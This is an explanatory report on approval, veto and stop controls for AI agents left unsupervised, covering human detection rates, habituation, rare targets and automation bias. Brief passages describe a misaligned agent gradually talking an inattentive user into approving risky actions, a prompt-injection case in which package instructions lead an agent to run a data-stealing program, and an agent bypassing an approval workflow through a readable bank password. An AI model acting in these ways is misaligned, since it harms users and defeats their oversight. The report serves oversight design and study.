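# Approval, escalation and stop controls for AI agents that act without live supervision

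## What it means to approve an action you are not watching

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that acts in a computer environment, such as by editing files, sending email, running programs or filling in forms. Some agents work for hours on a single assignment, and hardly anyone watches them for that long. Companies that still want a person to make the final decision on certain actions use an approval gate, a point at which the surrounding software holds an action until someone or something permits it. The person who permits or refuses the action is the approver.

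The problem is older than AI agents. Engineers who worked on remote-controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s had to decide how much a computer could do before a person agreed, and aviation researchers later asked airline pilots much the same question. Medicine, computer security and industrial safety also have records of people approving what a machine or a colleague proposes. Most research on people who approve the actions of AI agents dates from 2026. The older work applies only partly to AI agents, because many of the people in it were trained professionals at their posts, while the person approving an agent's actions may be off duty.

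### An agent at work overnight

An imaginary company of twelve people sells spare parts for coffee machines from its own web shop. The owner has given an agent access to the shop's code, the company mailbox and the account used to pay suppliers. At 11 p.m. she asks it to fix a fault in the checkout page, answer the day's customer email and pay the invoices due this week. She sleeps until 6:30 a.m., and from 7:45 to 8:30 she is on a train with a phone and an unreliable signal.

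During the night the agent reaches four actions for which the owner has required approval. At 01:10 the repaired checkout code is ready to go live. At 02:40 a €6,400 invoice from a regular supplier is ready for payment, to a different bank account from last month's, because an email the previous afternoon gave a new account number. At 04:05 the agent proposes to delete a table of old customer records that slows the shop down. At 05:20 it has an apology and a discount code ready for the 300 customers the checkout fault affected. The email about the bank account may come from the supplier or from a fraudster, and the agent's approval request could read the same either way.

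### Watching, consent, veto and audit

If the owner watched the agent live, she would see it open the email and copy the new number into the payment form, and she could step in at any moment. Under consent, the agent doesn't send the payment until she approves it. Under veto, the agent announces the payment and sends it unless she objects in time, say within thirty minutes. Under an audit, the agent sends the payment at 02:40 and she finds it in a log that morning.

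Consent and veto can look alike on a screen, since both show a person a proposed action and a button. They differ when the person doesn't respond, because a payment that needs consent is held, while one that is only subject to veto goes through. If an owner sleeps through a thirty-minute veto window that opens at 02:40, she can only review the payment afterwards, as in an audit, but the log will also record that she had a chance to object.

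Aviation researchers call these arrangements management-by-consent, in which the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement, and management-by-exception, in which it can start actions on its own. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the most common reason pilots gave was control. Their preference moved toward management-by-exception when time was short, the workload high and the task unimportant. The survey recorded pilots' preferences and did not measure how well they caught errors, although 78.2% of them had at some time been surprised by the automation. A pilot can also consent to a proposal without being well informed about it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated-descent scenarios to see how time pressure, display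 design and the type of conflict affected their ability to judge a machine's proposals.

The usual scale for consent and veto goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, covers how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and it distinguishes ten levels of automation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a short version, in which a person does everything at level 1 and the computer ignores the person at level 10. Level 5 is consent, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 is veto, where the human has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then must inform the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. An audit falls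 somewhere in levels 7 to 9, depending on who has to open the log.

According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant them as guidance for designers. Johnson and colleagues give reasons not to use them that way. The original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", and later writers applied it to whole systems. The overnight agent takes many steps, and its owner may set payments at level 5, replies to routine email at level 7 and file reading at level 10, so saying that the agent runs at level 5 would tell her very little.

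Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher-numbered level always gives the machine more power. They ask who holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. The owner faces a similar problem at 02:40. She can refuse the payment, but the agent has already chosen the invoice, the account and the description. They also note that at level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that someone is following along, yet the table lists no stop function. Approving an action beforehand and halting a running agent require separate controls, and a company needs to build both.

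For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, replaced the ten levels with five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted the five levels.

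The coffee-parts owner is an approver, at level 4. Users at this level can specify beforehand which actions need approval, and the agent then contacts them only about obstacles it cannot resolve alone: a failure that halts the work, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs sign-off. A level 3 agent would have asked her how to handle the invoices, but her level 4 agent has already chosen a method and asks her to approve it. An observer, at level 5, can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. The scheme has no separate level for veto.

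Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open three hard questions that matter to someone whose agent can move €6,400: how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions, and how to detect a misaligned agent (one whose objective runs contrary to its user's) that gradually talks an inattentive user into approving risky actions.

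Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that needs its user's help pose similar risks if the user can remove the obstacle with "a simple approval". Some AI companies' safety frameworks would rate the first agent as more dangerous, because they treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, including earning revenue, as a threshold of risk. Feng and colleagues offer no measurements to support their argument. It holds when the user approves every request, and weakens as the user refuses more of the harmful ones.

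A person who approves an action without having seen the work is at a disadvantage. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to divide effective oversight of an agent into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They argue that intervention is meaningful only when users have enough of the other three to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. An approval gate gives the owner control over the payment, but she sees only as much of the work as the request contains. One laboratory is a narrow base for a general theory, but the four components do help identify what a person loses by not watching.

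### How to count an approver's mistakes

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, and the harmful requests she permits are misses. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests she refuses. The number of misses and false refusals in a night also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and that the approver refuses half of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often real people detect harmful requests.

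| | Refused | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless requests | about 10 | about 988 | 998 |
| All requests | about 11 | about 989 | 1,000 |

This approver is right about 989 times in 1,000. An approver who says yes to everything without reading is right 998 times, because so few requests are harmful. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a gate. The detection rate is more useful here, since the approver who reads catches 50% of the harmful requests and the other catches none.

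Only 1 in 11 of her refusals stops anything harmful. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false refusal rate *f*, the share of refusals that are justified is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), which here is 0.001 / 0.01098, or about 9%. If 200 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and her detection and false refusal rates stayed the same, she would refuse 100 harmful requests and 8 harmless ones, and about 93% of her refusals would be justified. An experiment that includes many harmful requests may therefore overstate how often the same approver's refusals are justified at work, even if her detection rate is the same in both settings.

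The table gives averages, and individual batches will vary. If a batch contains two harmful requests and each has an even chance of detection, independently of the other, the approver catches both in a quarter of such batches, misses both in another quarter and lets at least one through in three quarters. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, because an owner who never compares account numbers will miss every fraud that the comparison would reveal.

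At four requests a night, 1,000 requests take 250 nights, and the owner receives a harmful one about every four months. Suppose she checked more carefully and detected 90% of the harmful requests, but also refused 5% of the harmless ones. Over the same 250 nights, she would stop, on average, fewer than one additional harmful request and refuse about 40 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each mistake. Delaying forty checkout repairs might be worse than allowing one bad discount code, but paying forty invoices a day late is probably better than sending €6,400 to a stranger's account.

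### How software holds an action

An agent that may wait overnight for approval has to be built to handle the pause. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that an agent's session can end during the wait on one of its platforms for running agents. If the agent's program blocks while it waits for a reviewer, it stops answering the platform's health checks, and the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS tells developers to put the wait in a separate thread or use asynchronous code. Developers can also save the agent's place in the work and let the agent stop.

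*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the documentation of the software hosting company Cloudflare, uses an expense claim as its example. The program, which Cloudflare calls a workflow, first checks that the amount is greater than zero. It then reports that a claim for that amount is waiting for approval and calls `waitForApproval`. Cloudflare stores the workflow's state at that point, so the wait can last for months without keeping an agent running. When the approver answers, the application calls a method that approves or rejects the workflow by its identifier. If the claim is approved, the workflow resumes at the line after the wait and processes it.

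The sample code allows seven days for an answer. If none comes, it reports that the approval has timed out and halts with an error, so it never treats silence as consent to pay the claim. Another part of the example schedules a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24. For the 02:40 payment request, the reminder would go out at 06:40, ten minutes after the owner gets up.

Small choices in such code affect what the gate protects. Cloudflare's sample checks the amount before the wait but not again afterwards. In its list of pending approvals, the amount is a placeholder zero, with a note that the real figure would come from the workflow. A developer who copies the example has to finish both the check and the amount field, or the owner may see zero instead of the payment amount.

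In Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, a workflow that needs approval issues a token and pauses. The token goes by queue, email or web address to a separate approval application, which shows the reviewer the decision to be made and then returns the token with a message of success or failure. The application holds the credentials, so the reviewer never handles the workflow's controls. AWS recommends storing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and making them available where the reviewer answers. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the workflow can turn to another reviewer or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. A log records who the reviewer was, what they decided, and when the request and answer were made.

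Both designs hold an action only if it has to pass through them. If the overnight agent can also read a file containing the bank password, it can pay the supplier without going through the workflow, and approval becomes optional. Only the component that executes approved payments should have the payment credentials.

The saved state covers only the agent's side. When the owner answers at 06:40, the program resumes from where it stopped at 02:40. While the owner slept, the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice, another customer may have hit the checkout fault, or a colleague may have changed the code that the agent proposed to put live.

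### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, the provider must deliver such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

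These requirements concern what a person can do. Article 14 sets no detection rate, and it does not generally require a person's consent before each action. It comes closest to doing so for certain remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under Union or national law. Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the person who operates the system. That saves staff but may make the two judgments less independent.

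The oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before the original date of 2 August 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use in Annex III, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

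The coffee-parts company would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and an agent that repairs a web shop and pays suppliers belongs to none of them. If the owner also had the agent sort job applications from the company mailbox, that work could trigger the high-risk rules.

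## Why people approve requests they have not read

The worked example used an invented figure of half for the share of harmful requests that the approver caught. The AI company Anthropic published a measured figure of 13.6% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its experiment studied Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before each command. In auto mode, a model called an automated reviewer permits or blocks actions instead of the user.

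The industry usually blames careless approval on "approval fatigue", a term that covers at least three causes: habituation to a familiar prompt, the rarity of harmful requests, and automation bias, or relying too much on the machine. Sending fewer prompts will reduce habituation but may not affect the other two causes.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

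The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 14%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Chance could move the testers' overall rate by about two percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the gap between them and auto mode.

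Anthropic doesn't give a false refusal rate (the share of harmless commands blocked) for either the people or the reviewer in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, so auto mode's 89% is hard to judge without that rate. The human result is poor whatever the rate.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. That kept people from learning to look for traps, but it also means the 13.6% could come from one tester in seven reading every prompt and the rest reading none, or from every tester reading about one prompt in seven. A company should choose its approvers more carefully in the first case and change its prompts in the second.

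The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless testers. Some of the fall may also be due to tiredness, since fifty prompts take time.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Someone who approves a deletion in a throwaway environment may have judged, correctly, that it held nothing of value. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were under evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. A developer working on a live system might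 do better or worse than 13.6%.

Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The announcement also gives data from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

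The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that the reviewer would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

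Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this. A careful person might not stop it either, since the command looks like routine setup. He plans to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

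### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, although it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone cannot settle the matter. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false refusal rate *f*, the share of requests that a person approves is

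1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

An approver with a 97% approval rate may be catching every harmful request or none of them. If 3% of requests are harmful, an approver who refuses exactly those approves 97%. If 0.2% are harmful, an approver who lets all of those through but refuses 3% of the harmless requests, for reasons of taste or convenience, also approves about 97%.

A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code. A rise from 93% to 97% could come from less careful users, an agent that makes fewer bad requests, or a different mix of prompts. The mix changes because users alter which requests reach them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks.

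Unlike the approval rate, the experiment involves a request that everyone agrees was harmful. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about 3% of the time, as real users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, which suggests that they paid some attention to what they were approving.

### The reasons practitioners give

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request: 31.8% check which file it names, and 25.2% look mainly at the command or title.

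Several interviewees complained about the number of prompts. One said that reading and approving them "really is exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool. One had worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

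Trust was a reason too. In the survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. Others relied on the sandbox, a closed-off workspace that limits what the agent can touch. Unlike people who approve requests because they are tired, these people have decided that something else makes their own reading less necessary.

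People still read some requests carefully after they stop reading others. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but people have to notice that a request is unusual before they have read it properly, and a payment to a familiar supplier doesn't look unusual.

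In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the 13.6% detection rate would suggest. The samples differ, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the two percentages don't directly contradict each other. But people are bad at judging their own inattention. A third of respondents admitted to becoming less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. We need experiments to find out why attention fails, and most of the useful ones predate AI agents.

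### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have met many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain unconsciously compares each later warning with that model and suppresses the response if the two match. The person then relies on their memory of the warning and takes in less of the one on the screen.

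Habituation to warnings can begin very early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues followed 15 people over five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and saw 260 images for three seconds each, 160 of them security warnings, while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, with a red background, an added symbol, or a movement such as a jiggle or zoom. The researchers mixed in software images participants had never seen, to tell habituation from general tiredness.

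Over the five days, the average number of points a participant's eyes rested on fell from 9.1 to 7.35 per image. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed. However, the participants in the scanner had nothing at stake and only rated how severe each warning seemed.

A second experiment by the same researchers tested more realistic decisions. For three weeks, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions those apps wanted. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, yet their adherence still fell substantially, though much less among people whose warnings varied in appearance. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent habituation by sending fewer prompts, because five a day is already few.

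Habituation also makes people miss changes in a prompt's wording, which is close to what happened to Anthropic's testers. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed at once. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third.

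*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software issued reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians heeded fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. A clinician who overrides a drug warning carries on with the prescription, much as an approver lets an agent carry on.

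Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Only one of six newly introduced reminders had a response that started high and then dropped, as would be expected if mere exposure were the cause. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients seen later in the season would already have had the injection elsewhere.

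Ancker and colleagues concluded that clinicians were coping with too much uninformative material in complex work and had not become desensitised. However, six reminders are a small sample, and monthly averages could not have revealed a drop that happens by the second exposure. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results do show that a prompt's usual content matters, as well as how often it appears. If a prompt has repeatedly contained nothing new, people may have sensibly learned to skip it.

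Ancker and colleagues also did not judge whether each override was a mistake. Many overrides are medically correct, and the records alone couldn't show how many patients were harmed because a clinician ignored an important alert.

### Rare targets

An approver who has never seen a harmful request has little reason to expect one in the next prompt. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in luggage. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that rarity led to "disturbingly inaccurate performance". In one mock baggage-screening task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did.

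Experts are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic, even though the X-rays were identical.

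The effect becomes severe when items are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a security-screening game for *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

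One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes what happens when targets become rare: searchers find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, answer "absent" faster and look at fewer objects before giving up. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, gives a reason why this could be rational. Let *L* be how many times likelier the evidence would be if the request were harmful than if it were harmless. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, an approver should refuse when

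*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss).

If 0.2% of requests are harmful and a missed harm is as bad as a false refusal, an approver should refuse only when the evidence is at least 499 times more likely to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one. If a missed harm is 500 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 1, and even a slight suspicion should be enough. An approver who almost never refuses may therefore be right about how rare harm is but underestimate how bad it would be. She may also never look at the evidence, because harmful requests are so rare that it is tempting not to read. The calculation covers only how to act on what she has read.

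Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different account. In their study, 60 people searched for a coloured letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or half of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that result holds more widely, people miss rare targets largely because the work is dull, and telling them to be more suspicious won't help when they are thinking about something else.

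Miss rates from picture searches should not be applied to reading commands, because an expert can look straight at an image and miss a small tumour, while a dangerous command may be obvious to anyone who reads it. But as in those searches, the target in Anthropic's test was rare. Testers saw only one dangerous prompt per session, and for those who had already seen 50 ordinary prompts, it made up less than 2% of the prompts so far.

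### Automation bias

A person can read every word of a request and still approve it because the machine proposed it. Checking a proposal takes effort, which is easy to skip when the system is usually right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research on this and on a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. An ordinary approval prompt shows the agent's choice first, often without a step for the approver to say what she would have done.

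In Olson and Sarter's simulator study, pilots received instructions from air traffic control, and the automation proposed how to carry them out. Every scenario contained a conflict. Either the instruction combined incompatible goals, or the automation implemented a sound instruction wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed actions go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault.

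This evidence is useful because the other two causes, habituation and the rarity of problems, explain so little of it. The pilots knew their equipment well, but eight short flights left little time for habituation to build up, and every flight included a conflict. The pilots also had the controller's instruction to compare with the proposal. To do that, they had to work out what the automation was about to do, and they often failed.

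This still doesn't prove that trust was the cause. Some pilots may have tried to check and failed because the display made the conflict hard to see. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show people identical proposals and tell half the people that a trainee had written them. If that half caught more errors than the rest, people's attitude to the machine would be the cause, but if both groups caught equally few, the cause would be the display or the difficulty of the task.

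Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing automated systems erodes the skills oversight needs, because people get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. But the same could happen to someone like the owner of the coffee-parts shop. After a year in which the agent has written all the checkout code, she may no longer be able to tell a good repair from a bad one, even when she is rested and attentive.

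### If nine prompts in ten disappeared

A company could cut the earlier 1,000 requests, 2 of which are harmful, to 100 by dropping 900 at random or by dropping 900 harmless ones. Nobody would drop requests at random in practice, but including that case helps to separate the causes. The table shows how each cause would affect the detection rate on the remaining requests.

| Cause | What it depends on | 900 dropped at random | 900 harmless ones dropped |
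|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | How many similar prompts the approver has seen | Detection rises | Detection rises |
| Rare targets | The share of requests that are harmful | Little change, as the share stays at 0.2% | Detection may rise, as the share grows to 2% |
| Automation bias | Whether the approver has her own grounds for a judgment | No change | No change, or a fall if she assumes that something has already checked the request |

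Reducing habituation by showing people fewer prompts may help only a little. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. If fewer prompts just kept people in that early state, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. But the testers may have already formed the habit of approving without reading, from years of clicking on dialog boxes. In that case, a long period with few prompts might help more than one short session can show.

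A modest gain in detection is also easily cancelled out if some harmful requests no longer need approval and go through unchecked. Suppose a company requires approval for fewer requests, and its detection rate rises from 13.6% to 17%. Since 13.6 / 17 is 0.8, its approvers stop as many harmful requests as before if four fifths of those requests still reach them. If fewer do, the approvers stop less harm than before, even though each of them is more alert.

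An automated reviewer that spares the owner most harmless requests will probably block many harmful ones too, so harmful requests will remain rare among those she sees. If the reviewer takes 1,000 requests, blocks 89% of the harmful ones, permits 900 of the harmless ones and sends her the rest, she receives about 98, of which 0.22 on average are harmful. The harmful share is still about 0.2%, and at the old pace of work she would see a harmful request about once in three years. The company is much safer, but the owner has even less reason to expect any given request to be harmful.

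Varying a prompt's appearance counters habituation but does not change how rare harmful requests are. Countering the effect of rarity requires making them more common, at least in the approver's experience. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to improve the search for rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right raised detection, and these also produced more false alarms. Showing approvers harmless fakes of dangerous requests could similarly improve detection, but with some additional refusals.

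Neither method gives the approver a way to check what the agent reports. The owner of the coffee-parts shop gets four requests a night, about as many as people in the three-week phone experiment saw in a day. Even if she halved that number or had the payment request arrive in red, the €6,400 invoice would still come with an account number that the agent copied from an email. To catch a fraud, she needs a source that the email couldn't have altered, such as the account used for last month's payment or a call to the supplier on a number she already had.

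## What tiredness and distraction change

The owner of the coffee-parts shop could look up last month's account number in a minute or two. She might do so one day and approve the same payment request without checking the next, and the difference may depend on how long she has been reviewing requests, how much she has slept and what else she is trying to finish. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from older research on people who watched radar screens, answered medical calls or ran simulated machinery, and it applies only partly to approving an agent's actions.

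### Long spells of watching

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, and the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on military crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with other tasks, this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

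They have argued since the 1960s about what causes it. A tiring observer may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities with a measure of sensitivity, *d′*. For an approver it would be

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false refusal rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose an approver starts by refusing 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and an hour later refuses 70% and 2.5%. Her *d′* is about 2.5 both times, so she can still tell the two kinds apart and has only become more reluctant to refuse. If she had still been refusing 5% of the harmless requests, her *d′* would have fallen to about 2.2, and she would have lost some of the ability itself.

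Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this argument through 75 years of experiments. A 1995 analysis by See and others covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, usually fell, with an average effect size of 0.71. That is a sizeable effect, but it can't be converted into a number of missed targets. Critics replied that some of the loss may not be real. Observers often raise hardly any false alarms, so their false alarm rate has little room to fall, and growing reluctance to report targets then looks like fading ability. Thomson and others tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. They included other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets, so that they could compare responses to the targets and the lookalikes. With these included, they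 found growing reluctance but no loss of sensitivity.

People may also stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, acknowledge that the question is still open, though they count the decline itself among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

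More is known about the remedies. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, unlike a blip on a radar screen. Klein and Feltmate summarise a 1971 survey in which Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal persists. The vigilance decrement is therefore mainly a problem for people who watch an agent's log scroll past live. It probably explains little of the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, since every prompt in that experiment waited for an answer. Someone working through a long queue may still have lapses, and the decline in detection is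 usually steeper when items arrive quickly.

### A night without sleep

It seems obvious that a sleepy person will check less. Researchers in Berlin tested this in 2011, and their sleepy participants checked more.

Thirty-two engineering students each supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. Half the students then had to make the repair themselves. For the other half, the aid made the whole repair once they confirmed, much as an agent does under consent. Everyone worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong, and the students could check its diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges. The aid was right every time until the end of the second session,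 when it misdiagnosed one fault.

Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 times in 100. Across the night session, students took longer to check a diagnosis (22.7 seconds against 19.6 by day) and opened more of the gauges they needed (97% against 92%). Whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also repaired it made no difference to how many students it misled.

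The daytime errors came from incomplete checks. Daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the gauges relevant to it, while those who rejected it had opened all of them.

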